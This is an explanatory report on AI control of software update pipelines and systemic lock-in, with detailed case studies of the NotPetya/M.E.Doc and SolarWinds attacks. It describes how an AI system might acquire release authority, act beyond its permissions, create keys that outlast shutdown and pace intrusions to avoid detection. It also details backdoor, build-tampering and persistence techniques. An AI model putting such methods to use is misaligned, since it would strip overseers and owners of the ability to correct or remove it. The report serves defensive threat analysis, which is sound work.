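# AI control of software update pipelines and the risk of permanent lock-in

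## How software updates work and what lock-in would mean

A software update replaces the installed version of a program or operating system with a new one. Most updates arrive over the internet and install with little human attention. The update pipeline is the chain of steps that produces and delivers them: writing the source code, building, signing, distribution and installation. Release authority is the practical power to make a new version reach users. A single release can change millions of machines overnight, including the keys and accounts that determine who may change those machines next. AI systems now do some of the work in these pipelines. If one of them came to hold release authority, whether people could take it back would depend first on what a machine checks before it installs an update and what the update can do afterwards.

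### From source code to installation

A small fix to a text editor starts as a change to the source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a shared repository. A developer proposes the change and, in a careful project, a second person reviews it. Anyone with write access can alter the code at this point, and so can the repository's administrators and the company that hosts it. *Supply chain threats*, part of the security framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), gives a real case for nearly every stage of the pipeline. A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used repository access to redirect cryptocurrency to themself. Another attacker broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes. Administrators can also bypass review. In a scenario from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, an administrator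 switches off the review requirement, pushes a change and switches the requirement back on. The machine that will eventually run the editor does not check who changed the source code or whether anyone reviewed it.

Next, a build server turns the source code into files a machine can run. It usually pulls in other people's components from a package registry, an online store of software components such as npm or PyPI. Whoever controls the build settings, the build server or one of those components can change the result without touching the editor's own source. In the event-stream attack, an attacker who controlled an innocuous-looking component published a malicious version of it with no matching change in its source code. A provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how software was built, would expose such a mismatch to anyone who checked. Few people can check, because most software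 is, according to SLSA, difficult if not impossible to trace securely back to its source. The standards are also new. SLSA (2025) did not cover writing, reviewing and managing source code until version 1.2, in November 2025. Ordinary machines do not check how the updates they receive were built.

The receiving machine does check the update's signature. The publisher has a secret signing key, which it uses to mark software as its own, and a matching public key that anyone may know. Software on the receiving machine uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the file. The key or certificate that the machine already holds for this purpose is called its trust anchor. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates the developer who submits code from the signer who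 guards the key, and says the signer should confirm that the developer may request a signature. A valid signature then establishes who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has modified it since, but not that the code is harmless. The bulletin lists the signing of malicious code as a separate threat from theft of the key, because an intruder who can get a file into the signing queue can have it signed without stealing the key.

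The security of software updates can depend on a single key. Ubuntu's *apt-secure* manual page describes how Ubuntu and related Linux systems check updates. A package's maintainer signs the upload with a personal key. The archive verifies that signature, removes it, and records a checksum, a short number computed from the package's contents. It collects the checksums of all packages into an index, puts the index's checksum into a final file, and signs that file with the archive's own key. A user's machine checks this last signature, then uses the checksums to verify the index and the package. According to the manual page, this method gives no protection if someone compromises the signing server or the archive key.

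Signatures matter most during distribution. Copies of the editor's update go out to download servers, many of them run by third parties, and if a server operator or network intruder alters a copy, its signature is no longer valid. This protects users only if the editor installed on their machines checks the signature properly. Schneier (2026), in *Backdoor in Notepad++*, relays an account from the makers of Notepad++, a real text editor. Attackers who had compromised its hosting provider sent selected users' update requests to malicious servers, exploiting weak update verification in older versions of the editor. The provider's server remained compromised until September 2, 2025, but the attackers kept working credentials for its internal services until December 2. According to ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026),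 version 8.9.2 verifies two signatures, one on the installer and one on the update notice from the editor's official domain.

Installation is the last step, and a machine's own administrators can still delay or refuse the update at this point. If they do nothing, the update client (the program that fetches and installs new versions) unpacks the files and runs any scripts that came with them. The client has verified that somebody with access to the right key signed the package, but it has not checked how the change was written, who approved it or what it will do.

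### What an installed update can change

Update clients run with high privileges because they replace files that ordinary programs may not touch. On Linux this means running as root, the user account that can alter anything on the system. According to a 2015 Debian Wiki page, the installer on Debian, the Linux system from which Ubuntu derives, runs every package's scripts as root and lets the package write files anywhere. An attacker who controls a minor utility therefore gains as much access as one who controls a core component. Wise (2018), replying to a complaint about this on a Debian mailing list, listed some of the things a package can install to gain root access: scheduled jobs, system services, keys for the update client, and the files that specify which users may act as administrators.

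Phone apps and sandboxed desktop formats such as Flatpak are more confined. Android, for example, accepts a new version of an app only if it is signed with the same key as the old one. But these limits apply only to applications. Someone still has to update the operating system, and those updates must be able to rewrite it.

An update can replace the trust anchor, the administrator accounts and the address the next update comes from. Publishers routinely use these powers for good reasons. When installed, most of Google's Linux packages configure the machine to trust Google's signing key. Installing Chrome on Linux also adds the address of the repository that supplies its later versions, according to Google's *Manage Chrome browser updates (Linux)*.

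Publishers also cannot stop replacing trust anchors, because keys leak and certificates expire. According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*, certificates that Windows machines use to recognise the company's update servers will expire in May and June 2027. Microsoft delivers the replacements in its ordinary monthly updates. Even without an attack, a machine on a supported version that misses them will lose access to Windows Update, and its administrator will have to fetch the missing update from a separate download site or distribute it with other management tools.

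The same channel reaches below the operating system. Secure Boot, a check built into a computer's firmware, lets only approved software start the machine. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy of keys with a "platform key" at the top, which typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer. Holders of the keys below it, including Microsoft, can edit the lists of permitted and forbidden start-up software. The 2011 certificates in this system began to expire in June 2026, and most personal machines receive the new ones automatically, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). A machine that misses them still starts and gets standard updates, but it can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process.

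The Fedora Project, which makes another Linux system, replaced its signing keys in 2008 after intruders got into its servers, although it found no evidence that they had the passphrase to its signing key. Edge's *Fedora distributes new keys* (2008) explains that one update carried both the new public key and the name of a new repository. The project had to sign that update with the old, suspect key because existing machines would accept nothing else. Fedora Project's *New Signing Key* lists a later update to remove the old key from users' machines and warns that systems without the new key might receive no further updates. Users had to approve the new key and could compare its fingerprint with the one on the project's website, but a member of Fedora's infrastructure team pointed out in a comment on Edge's article that a common setting for unattended updates accepted the key automatically.

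A hostile takeover would introduce a new key and a new address and remove the old key, just as Fedora's rescue did. Unless someone compares fingerprints, a machine cannot distinguish the publisher from anyone else who can sign with the publisher's key.

### A thousand machines

Suppose a vendor maintains 1,000 machines. Each holds one trust anchor, key A, and fetches its updates from the vendor's server. Someone who can sign with key A publishes an update that replaces key A with key B, points the update client to a different server, and deletes the administrators' accounts. All 1,000 machines, working as designed, check the signature against key A, find it valid and install the update.

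The vendor notices the next morning and prepares a correction, signed with key A. The machines no longer look for updates at the vendor's address, and if they did, they would check the correction against key B and reject it. Revoking key A, which means declaring it no longer valid, would not help because no machine relies on it any more. Even if a court gave the vendor control of the new server, the vendor could not produce a signature that fits key B. The vendor's staff could have logged in remotely and restored key A in an afternoon, but the administrator accounts they would need are gone. Unless the vendor finds a security flaw that lets it break in, someone has to visit each machine, erase it and reinstall the software from a clean copy.

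If repairing a machine after a hostile update takes half an hour, repairing 1,000 machines would take one technician 500 hours, or twelve and a half weeks, which is unpleasant but feasible. Repairing ten million machines would take five million hours, or roughly 2,500 person-years, yet publishing the hostile update to that many machines takes hardly more effort than publishing it to 1,000.

A milder version of this happened on January 20, 2026. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) describes how attackers got into a regional update server of eScan, an antivirus product from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies, and sent customers a malicious file. eScan's own components ran the file even though its signature was invalid. The file tried to redirect eScan's update server names to a useless address, and it changed the date of the last update so that users would see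 a recent one. On Kaspersky's test machine, the antivirus's self-protection blocked the redirection, but updates still failed afterwards. SecurityWeek reported that Morphisec, the security company that first investigated, concluded that automatic repair was impossible and that customers would have to contact eScan themselves. MicroWorld wrote a repair tool and sent it out on request.

The damage was limited. Distribution lasted about two hours, according to TechRadar's *Top antivirus hacked to push out a malicious update*, and Kaspersky counted infection attempts on hundreds of machines. The attackers had cut the connection to the vendor but had not taken over the administrators' accounts, so customers could run the repair tool and keep their installations.

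### Three conditions for systemic lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which those who should be able to change or remove a controller no longer can, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. For control of updates to amount to systemic lock-in, three conditions have to hold at once:

1. The controller reaches a large share of the machines that an organisation, an industry or a society depends on.
2. It can change who is authorised, by replacing keys, accounts or update addresses.
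3. No independent recovery path remains, meaning no way to restore a machine that the update pipeline cannot alter.

The thousand machines fully satisfy the second condition. They fail the first unless the organisation owns little else, and they fail the third because a technician with a clean copy can still reinstall them. The eScan attack also fell well short of lock-in. Microsoft meets the first two conditions every month because it is a large vendor that rotates its certificates. The third condition separates ordinary software maintenance from lock-in, which is why installation media and separate download sites are important.

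Neither "large share" nor "prohibitive cost" has a natural threshold. A workable test is whether the machines outside the controller's reach, and the people who can operate them, are enough to rebuild the machines inside it. Reinstalling software by hand is possible in principle at any scale, but it stops being a way to recover if the technicians' laptops, the servers that hold the clean copies and the systems for ordering spare parts all take updates from the same source.

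Systemic lock-in differs from commercial vendor lock-in. A company that has stored its records in one supplier's format and trained its staff on that supplier's software may find switching too expensive. But it still controls its own administrator accounts, it can sue, and it can pay the cost of leaving if prices rise far enough. Under systemic lock-in, the controller decides whose instructions the machines accept, so the owner can no longer pay to leave. Commercial lock-in can contribute to systemic lock-in, because when many organizations depend on a few suppliers, a single update pipeline reaches many machines.

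### What an AI system might hold, and how it might come to hold it

An AI system can take part in an update pipeline without controlling it. In the least powerful role, it proposes code changes and people decide whether to accept them. The protection this gives depends on how well they review the code. Reviewers may approve changes without looking at them or be deceived by code that only looks benign, and the SLSA framework lists both as threats it does not currently address.

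Approving a change is a larger power than writing one, and combining the two is dangerous. A person who controls both a personal account and a robot account with review rights can already write a change under one and approve it under the other. SLSA recommends either barring such robot accounts from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews. An AI system that reviews code written by another copy of itself raises the same problem, because the two copies may not judge the code independently.

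Publishing means making the new version available to users, and someone who can publish may be able to bypass approval. An attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file directly in the storage from which customers of Codecov, a software-testing company, downloaded its product, so reviewing the source code would not have caught it.

The most powerful role is holding the root keys, which authorise other keys, because the holder can reassign all the other roles. Google's signing service for Android apps shows how this role differs from publishing. A developer submits an app with an "upload key", and Google signs the version that users receive with a separate key that it holds. If the developer loses the upload key or someone steals it, Google can reset it. An AI system with only an upload key could be removed in the same way, but one that held the final signing key and the means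 to replace it might not be. For that reason, some designs use threshold signing, which requires several separate key holders to approve a change.

An AI system can come to hold these roles in three ways. The most common is delegation, in which people give the system credentials because it saves them work. The second is hijacking, in which an outsider steals the system's credentials or plants instructions in the material it reads, and then acts through it. The third is unauthorised action by the system itself, which uses access nobody meant it to use or obtains access nobody gave it. Delegation often makes the other two easier, because a system that already has release credentials is much more useful to a hijacker and needs fewer steps to act on its own.

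How the AI system came to control the update pipeline affects what people must do to regain control. If they delegated control, they can withdraw the permission, provided they still control the access control (the accounts, keys and permissions that determine who may do what). If an outsider hijacked the system, they must find every credential the outsider took, and they can easily miss one. The Notepad++ attackers, for example, kept theirs for three months after losing the server. If the system acted on its own, people must also find any accounts or keys it created, which may keep working after it is shut down.

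Eight incidents between 2017 and 2026 give evidence of how far these dangers go in practice, and they can be compared on three measures. Spread is how many machines or accounts a change reached, and whether it also granted new access. Time unnoticed is how long a harmful change was out before anyone recognised it as harmful. During that time, an intruder can use access gained through the change to create their own keys and accounts. Recovery covers what people had to do to regain control, how long it took, and whether they used means outside the pipeline that had failed.

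## NotPetya and the hijacked updates of a Ukrainian tax program (2017)

On June 27, 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya disabled computers across Ukraine and in multinational companies that did business there. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, but its makers had done what they could to prevent decryption. It got in through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that businesses use to file taxes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study for the US Department of Energy, puts the damage at about $10 billion across at least 65 countries, with three quarters of reported infections in Ukraine. The US and British governments attributed the attack to Russia in February 2018, as Meyer reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018).

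### Three backdoored updates

Andy Greenberg, a reporter who spent months investigating the attack, said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that M.E.Doc's maker was a small family business in Kyiv. Yet about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the program, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, a report by the Cisco Talos security researchers who examined the company's servers.

ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) traces how the attackers used that reach. ESET, a Slovak security company, examined every M.E.Doc update released in 2017 up to the attack and found a backdoor, meaning hidden code that lets an outsider run commands, in at least three of them, released on April 14, May 15 and June 22. The eleven other updates that ESET lists between the second half of April and June 21 were clean, so the attackers did not control every release. On May 18 they pushed different ransomware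 through M.E.Doc, but it infected few machines. ESET hypothesizes that the attackers had not expected the vendor's clean update of May 17, which most users had already installed, overwriting the backdoor.

The backdoor was in one 5-megabyte module of the roughly 1.5-gigabyte program, and ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written it without M.E.Doc's source code. The attackers attached it to the function that checks for new updates. It collected the official identification number of each organisation whose accounts were on the machine, along with email usernames and passwords, and sent them to M.E.Doc's own update server inside update requests. Commands came back the same way, so anyone watching the network would have seen an accounting program contacting its vendor. The attackers could use the identification numbers to tell exactly whose machine they had reached, and one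 of the backdoor's six commands let them save a file on it and run it.

The attack on June 27 came 74 days after the first backdoored update, on April 14. ESET published its description of the backdoor on July 4, 81 days after that update. Both intervals are minimums, because ESET could not rule out other backdoors in so large a program and did not know how long the attackers had been using this one.

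### The attack on June 27

Technical evidence from ESET and Cisco Talos indicates that the June 22 update carried only the backdoor, and that NotPetya came through it on June 27. Idaho National Laboratory instead writes that NotPetya arrived with the June 22 update and lay dormant for five days.

Cisco's investigators worked from M.E.Doc's server logs, with the company's cooperation. On the morning of June 27, someone used an administrator's stolen credentials to log in, obtained root access and changed the web server's settings so that it forwarded update requests to a machine the attackers controlled. Log entries from this rerouting run from 9:11:59 to 12:31:12 UTC, and Cisco saw no newly infected organisations outside that window of 3 hours and 19 minutes. Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine, or about ten a minute. The backdoor fetched and ran the malicious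 file itself, so the file never had to go through a normal update installation.

At 12:33 the attackers restored the original settings. That evening somebody wiped the machine they had been using. Greenberg recounts that about a week later, armed police raided the vendor's office and took the update server away.

By then the attackers had no more use for their access. Cisco Talos pointed out that they had given up the ability to run any code they liked at most Ukrainian businesses, and judged with moderate confidence that they would have done this only if they had similar access to their most important targets or could easily get it. For weeks they could have used the backdoor to create accounts or install keys on their victims' machines, but they used it for destruction instead. NotPetya is therefore good evidence of how far one vendor's updates can reach and how hard it is to rebuild afterwards,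 but it offers little evidence about removing an intruder who means to stay.

### From one server to a whole company

The backdoor gave the attackers access only to machines that ran M.E.Doc. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company that carries about a fifth of the world's trade, Greenberg knew of only one such machine, in an office in Odesa. The rest of the damage occurred as NotPetya then spread inside each victim's network.

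Windows kept the credentials of people who had logged in to a machine in memory, so that they did not have to retype their passwords for every shared drive or mailbox. NotPetya extracted these credentials with a version of a tool called Mimikatz, used them to log in to neighbouring machines, and started a copy of itself there with standard Windows administration tools. It could then collect more credentials from each new machine. It also had two exploits for Windows machines that lacked a recent security patch. On the day of the attack, Cisco Talos noted that NotPetya did not appear to have a component for scanning outside networks, but it could still spread through a company's internal network from a Ukrainian branch to offices in other countries.

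Maersk had installed the patch against EternalBlue, the better known of the two exploits. Its technology chief, Adam Banks, explained at a London conference in 2019 why that was not enough, as reported in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. The M.E.Doc server was due to move to the cloud, and on June 26 a domain administrator, whose account had authority across the company's Windows network, logged on to it, took an inventory and logged off. The next day, the first credential NotPetya stole was that administrator's. Banks said that within seven minutes the malware had infected 55,000 user machines and 7,000 servers and had basically run out of things to infect.

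That is almost 150 machines a second. The figure comes from Maersk, and its head of security, Andy Powell, also said seven minutes, but neither published logs to support it. The totals are rough too, because Banks said in the same talk that Maersk had 6,200 servers. Still, people would not have had time to react even if the figures were corrected by any plausible amount. Encrypting the infected machines took about an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Banks recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that the network shutdown he ordered took six to eight hours. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

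Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if Maersk's administrators had held their privileges only on request and for limited periods. The hijacked update infected one server, and a single account with excessive privileges let the malware spread to nearly all the other machines. A program installed on a handful of machines can therefore threaten a whole organisation if one of them holds a credential with broad access.

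### Rebuilding 49,000 computers

Maersk first looked for a way to decrypt its machines. Microsoft broke the encryption on one, but according to Darknet Diaries this took 22,000 hours of computing time, and each of the others would have had to be decrypted separately. At that rate, decrypting Maersk's 49,000 damaged computers would have taken about a billion hours, so the company decided to rebuild from scratch.

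In 2019, Banks listed losses that included 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of Maersk's 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of its 1,200 applications. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, had given somewhat different figures at Davos in January 2018. He said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as ITPro reported in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. According to Supply Chain Dive, he said this would normally take six months.

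Maersk's full recovery took longer than ten days. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the company took 13 days to restore its global applications and some business functions, and several weeks to restore everything. In 2025, Banks said the recovery took three months.

This depended heavily on outside help. Banks had about 2,000 technology staff and brought in another 10,000 people from the consulting firm Deloitte and from IBM. Maersk planned to send every office a clean version of Windows on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. It instead sent the files over the internal networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where people copied them onto sticks. Employees organised themselves in WhatsApp groups on their own phones. Port authorities let Maersk move containers for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. Banks said 95%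 of containers arrived on time.

Maersk was far from lock-in by the test proposed earlier, because the phone networks, its suppliers and most of its partners were still working and could help it rebuild. NotPetya had disabled nearly all of Maersk's Windows machines but only a small fraction of the world's. When Banks rang Microsoft's chief executive, he learned that someone else had already made a similar call that day. If NotPetya had also taken down Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, Maersk would have had no clean networks to borrow and far fewer people to call on.

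### The lost directory

The company's worst loss was its domain controllers. A domain controller is a server that holds the directory of a Windows network, which records who has an account, what proves their identity, and what each account may do. When an employee logs on or opens a shared folder, a domain controller verifies the account. Microsoft's directory software is called Active Directory. In this report's terms, the directory is the core of an organisation's access control.

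Without the directory, a freshly installed laptop is of limited use. The company's servers have no list of accounts to check requests against, and the administrators doing the repairs have lost their own company accounts too. Somebody would have to recreate the accounts and permissions of a company with about 120,000 employees before the rebuilt machines could work together again. Powell said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that until the directory is back, "you can't repair anything else."

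Greenberg says Maersk had more than a hundred domain controllers, and The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* gives the number as 150. Each served as a backup for the others. This protects well against a disk failure or a fire, since any surviving controller can replace the one that is lost, but not against a program that can log in to all of them at once with an administrator's credentials. The controllers had to be connected to stay up to date, and the same connection exposed them to NotPetya. Powell said the attack took out both the primary and the backup directory systems, which Maersk had never thought possible.

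Other backups survived. Banks recalled that NotPetya had not infected the mainframes, the Linux machines or the main storage network, so Maersk could still recover data from them. But the index of what each backup contained was on an infected Windows server.

After a search, Maersk's staff found one intact domain controller in West Africa. Accounts agree that it survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, but they differ on where it was and how the data reached the recovery centre at Maidenhead, near London. In Greenberg's well-known version, it was in Ghana. The connection from there was too slow to send the data, and the local staff had no British visas, so they flew to Nigeria and handed the data to colleagues who carried it to Maidenhead. Maersk executives Powell and Banks both placed the machine in the Lagos office. Banks said that the power had been off for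 48 hours and that a company jet collected the local administrator and the hard drive. Banks ran the recovery, so his account is probably more reliable, although a handover in Nigeria would explain why the accounts differ.

Restoring the directory took nine days even with that copy, and Powell thought companies should aim for one day. He also said that Maersk recovered only because of the Lagos copy and that the attack was at one point during those nine days "an extinction-level event", according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. But Banks, who was at Maersk during the attack (Powell joined a year later), estimated that the copy had saved up to four weeks. If he is right, Maersk could have rebuilt its directory by hand, though it might have gone another four weeks without working systems. Whether it could have survived that long is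 more a commercial question than a technical one.

The copy was also usable because NotPetya had destroyed the directory without first altering it. An intruder who wanted to keep control would leave the directory running and add accounts to it. Restoring a copy from two days earlier would bring those accounts back. With a backdoor that had gone unnoticed for 74 days, any copy made in that time would have been suspect.

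Maersk's domain controller was disconnected because of a power cut, not by design. If the power had come back before the attack, the machine would have rejoined the network and NotPetya would probably have wiped it with the rest. "We were lucky," Powell said. He and Banks concluded that a backup attached to the network is no longer safe. Powell wanted companies to keep offline copies on purpose and check regularly that they work.

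## SolarWinds and the backdoor inside a signed update (2019–2020)

The NotPetya attackers used their access to destroy data, but the people who broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, wanted to read other organisations' email and files for as long as they could, so they worked to keep their access and hide it. They put a backdoor into Orion, a SolarWinds product that monitors and configures the machines on a large network. Orion was a valuable target because administrators commonly give it sweeping privileges to do this work, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

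### A source file swapped during the build

Orion's source code stayed clean throughout. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* places the tampering in the automated build environment. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the intruders left there. CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping SolarWinds investigate. In outline, the insertion went like this:

1. The tool, Sunspot, ran in the background on a build server and checked every second whether a build of Orion had started.
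2. When one had, Sunspot replaced a single source file with a copy that also contained the backdoor. It did this before the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, had read the file.
3. The compiler built Orion from the tampered file and all the genuine ones.
4. When the build ended, Sunspot put the original file back.
5. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its real certificate and published it.

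A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen only SolarWinds' own code. The intruders' main risk was a failed build, which developers would have investigated. Sunspot therefore checked that the file was exactly the version it expected before replacing it, and the added code switched off compiler warnings that might have drawn attention.

Customers' machines correctly verified the update's signature as valid. The intruders did not need to steal the signing key, because SolarWinds signed the update with the backdoor already inside, a danger Cooper and colleagues had warned of in 2018. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the backdoor, because the compiler used a different file from the one reviewers would have read.

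Building the same source code on a second, independent machine and comparing the results would probably have exposed the change. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to break into all three. But if all three used the same tampered compiler, it could insert the same backdoor into each build, and the comparison would not detect it.

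Other companies were exposed to the same method. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, told the Senate Intelligence Committee at its *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that an attack on the build process is "more portable" than one on a product's source code. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* says the company's way of building software was common throughout the industry.

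### Fourteen months from test to disclosure

SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in. In January 2021 it dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gives the date as September 4. By May 2021 the company had found evidence of stolen credentials and persistent access at least nine months before October 2019, which moves the start back to about January 2019. The intruders probably copied source code during this time, although SolarWinds could not determine what was in the files they took.

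In October 2019, the attackers inserted harmless code into a release of Orion to test whether it would reach customers. It did, and nobody noticed, according to Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign*. CISA lists this version as "Tampered but not backdoored". The next four patches to it were clean.

Sunspot dates from February 20, 2020. The backdoor it inserted, Sunburst, was in a component that SolarWinds signed on March 24, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). SolarWinds released backdoored versions between March and June. In June the intruders removed the backdoor code from SolarWinds' systems, and later versions were clean. Installing one of those would have overwritten the backdoor without the customer knowing it was there, much as M.E.Doc's clean update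 of May 17 did in Ukraine.

SolarWinds learned of the backdoor from FireEye on December 12, 2020. That was 263 days after the backdoored update was signed on March 24, more than three times as long as the M.E.Doc backdoor went without a public description. By then, the test code had been out for about fourteen months.

Even careful customers had little chance of catching the Sunburst backdoor. It stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so testing the update on a spare machine for a few days would have shown nothing. It then disguised its messages as ordinary Orion traffic, and it stayed inactive when certain security tools were running. Waiting a month before installing would not have helped, because the backdoor was still unknown after eight months.

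Two customers reported suspicious activity that SolarWinds connected with Sunburst only in hindsight. SolarWinds investigated the first report with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. The second report, in November 2020, did not lead to the backdoor's discovery either.

### 18,000 customers and fewer than 100 break-ins

SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and said that fewer than 18,000 of them might have received the backdoor, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. The 18,000 figure comes from SolarWinds' download records and is an upper limit on how many organisations installed the update or were hacked through it, though news reports often gave it as the actual number. Some customers never installed what they had downloaded, and others installed it on servers with no internet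 access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators.

By May 2021 SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had used Sunburst to hack fewer than 100 customers, or roughly one in 180 of those who had downloaded it. It based this estimate on a sample of records showing which internet addresses affected servers had looked up. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but others reached similar estimates. Mandia told the senators that the group had broken into "another 60-plus, if not 100" organisations, as quoted in Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

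Neither count covers the whole operation. CISA found that the same intruders also entered networks by guessing passwords and using poorly secured administrator credentials. Some of their victims did not use Orion.

The two counts differ because the intruders chose which networks to pursue after the backdoor's first message identified them, and each break-in took manual effort. Senator Marco Rubio said at the hearing that the intruders had used separate infrastructure and methods for every victim. Mandia said they would spend three hours on FireEye's systems one day and return a week later for a couple more, because they had so many other organisations to attend to.

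A shortage of people to carry out intrusions may therefore have limited the operation as much as the attackers' choice did. An AI system that could run thousands of intrusions in parallel would be less constrained. It would still have a reason to hold back, because each additional victim increases the chance of discovery, and when one victim found Sunburst, the backdoor became useless everywhere.

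Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, noted that the intruders could have done far more destructive things to thousands of companies. Rubio shared the worry but said the evidence so far pointed to a successful intelligence operation. Both are right, but Warner's point matters more for the question of control, because for months the intruders had a way into far more organisations than they used, and only their own priorities limited the damage.

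### Forged tokens and added credentials

The intruders got in through Orion. To stay, they targeted access control, particularly the systems that let an employee sign in once and then use many services.

When an employee signs in through single sign-on, the organisation's identity server checks their password and usually a second factor, such as a code from a phone. It then issues a token, a short digital statement of who the person is, and signs it with a secret key. Email, file storage and other cloud services check the signature and let the employee in without asking for the password again. Most organisations' tokens expire after an hour.

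Token-based sign-in has the same weakness as software updates. Each cloud service holds a trust anchor and accepts whatever the matching key has signed. Once the intruders had administrator rights over an organisation's directory, they could obtain the key that signed its tokens and forge tokens in any employee's name. CISA calls these tokens "unauthorized but valid", and the services could not distinguish them from real ones. Changing an employee's password or requiring a second factor did not help, because a forged token skips the step at which the identity server asks for them.

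An organisation can stop intruders from forging tokens with a stolen key by replacing the key, but these intruders also gave themselves access that did not depend on it. Programs that work with an organisation's cloud data, such as one that backs up mailboxes, have their own credentials. CISA saw the intruders add new credentials to programs that already had permission to read data. Any logs of this access would show a familiar program doing its usual work, and some Microsoft subscriptions did not log this kind of access.

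Microsoft reported another method, which CISA believed the intruders had used in at least one case it handled. It involved changing the settings that determine whose tokens an organisation's systems accept, so that people could sign in through infrastructure the organisation did not know about. The equivalent in an update system would be installing a second trust anchor beside the first.

With access like this, the intruders no longer needed the backdoor, which could only expose them. FireEye found that they routinely removed their backdoors once they could log in with legitimate credentials, so a search that found no trace of Sunburst was weak evidence that a network was free of intruders. CISA told organisations to assume that intruders were inside if the network's contact with the backdoor's server had stopped suddenly before December 14, 2020, and the defenders had not stopped it themselves.

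The same problem limited how much outsiders could help. FireEye discovered that Sunburst contained a "kill switch" that would shut it down. In mid-December, FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, an internet domain company, to trigger it everywhere. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), Mandia told the House of Representatives that the kill switch did not remove the intruders from networks they had already infiltrated.

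### A second phone at FireEye

FireEye was among the fewer than 100. The company's business is investigating break-ins, and it had handled more than 1,000 in 2020. In late November its staff followed up an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive sign-in codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but this employee had not registered a new device, which meant somebody else had access to the account.

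FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. They soon concluded that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, and on December 8 the company announced that it had been hacked. It still did not know how the intruders had got in. After exhausting nearly every other lead, investigators turned to the SolarWinds server that held the earliest trace of the intruders. They took apart the server's Orion software, converting its machine code into a form they could read. Charles Carmakal, a senior FireEye executive, said they went through 50,000 lines of code, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day.

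The first clue to the intrusion was a change to access control, an extra phone added to one account. No one had noticed the tampered update, although thousands of organisations had downloaded it, some of them with large security teams. FireEye traced this clue to the update only because it had the people and skills to keep investigating after the obvious explanations failed. Most victims lacked both and, according to Mandia, did not know they had been compromised until the police or a business partner told them.

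Warner noted that the US government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity apparatus had also missed the operation. He wondered whether, without FireEye, everyone would "still be in the dark today". Nobody can answer that, but the two customer reports that came to nothing suggest the backdoor could have stayed hidden much longer.

### Disconnecting Orion

CISA issued an emergency directive, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, on December 13, 2020, the same day FireEye published. It ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately and to report back by noon the next day. Disconnection was the only remedy known at the time. Agencies also had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and wait for CISA's permission before using any new patch from SolarWinds.

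On January 6, 2021, CISA let most agencies use Orion again if they ran a version that the National Security Agency had examined and found free of the backdoor, blocked Orion from the internet, and accepted the remaining risk. CISA thought the intruders had spent so long in SolarWinds' build process that they probably knew Orion's code well enough to find weaknesses nobody else had noticed, and removing the backdoor would not fix those.

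The January rules also required agencies to install later Orion updates within 48 hours. Delaying updates leaves known flaws open, so agencies went back to promptly installing updates from the pipeline that had delivered the backdoor. Rubio had said the most insidious part of the operation was that it turned the standard advice to install updates promptly against the people who followed it.

### Evicting the intruders

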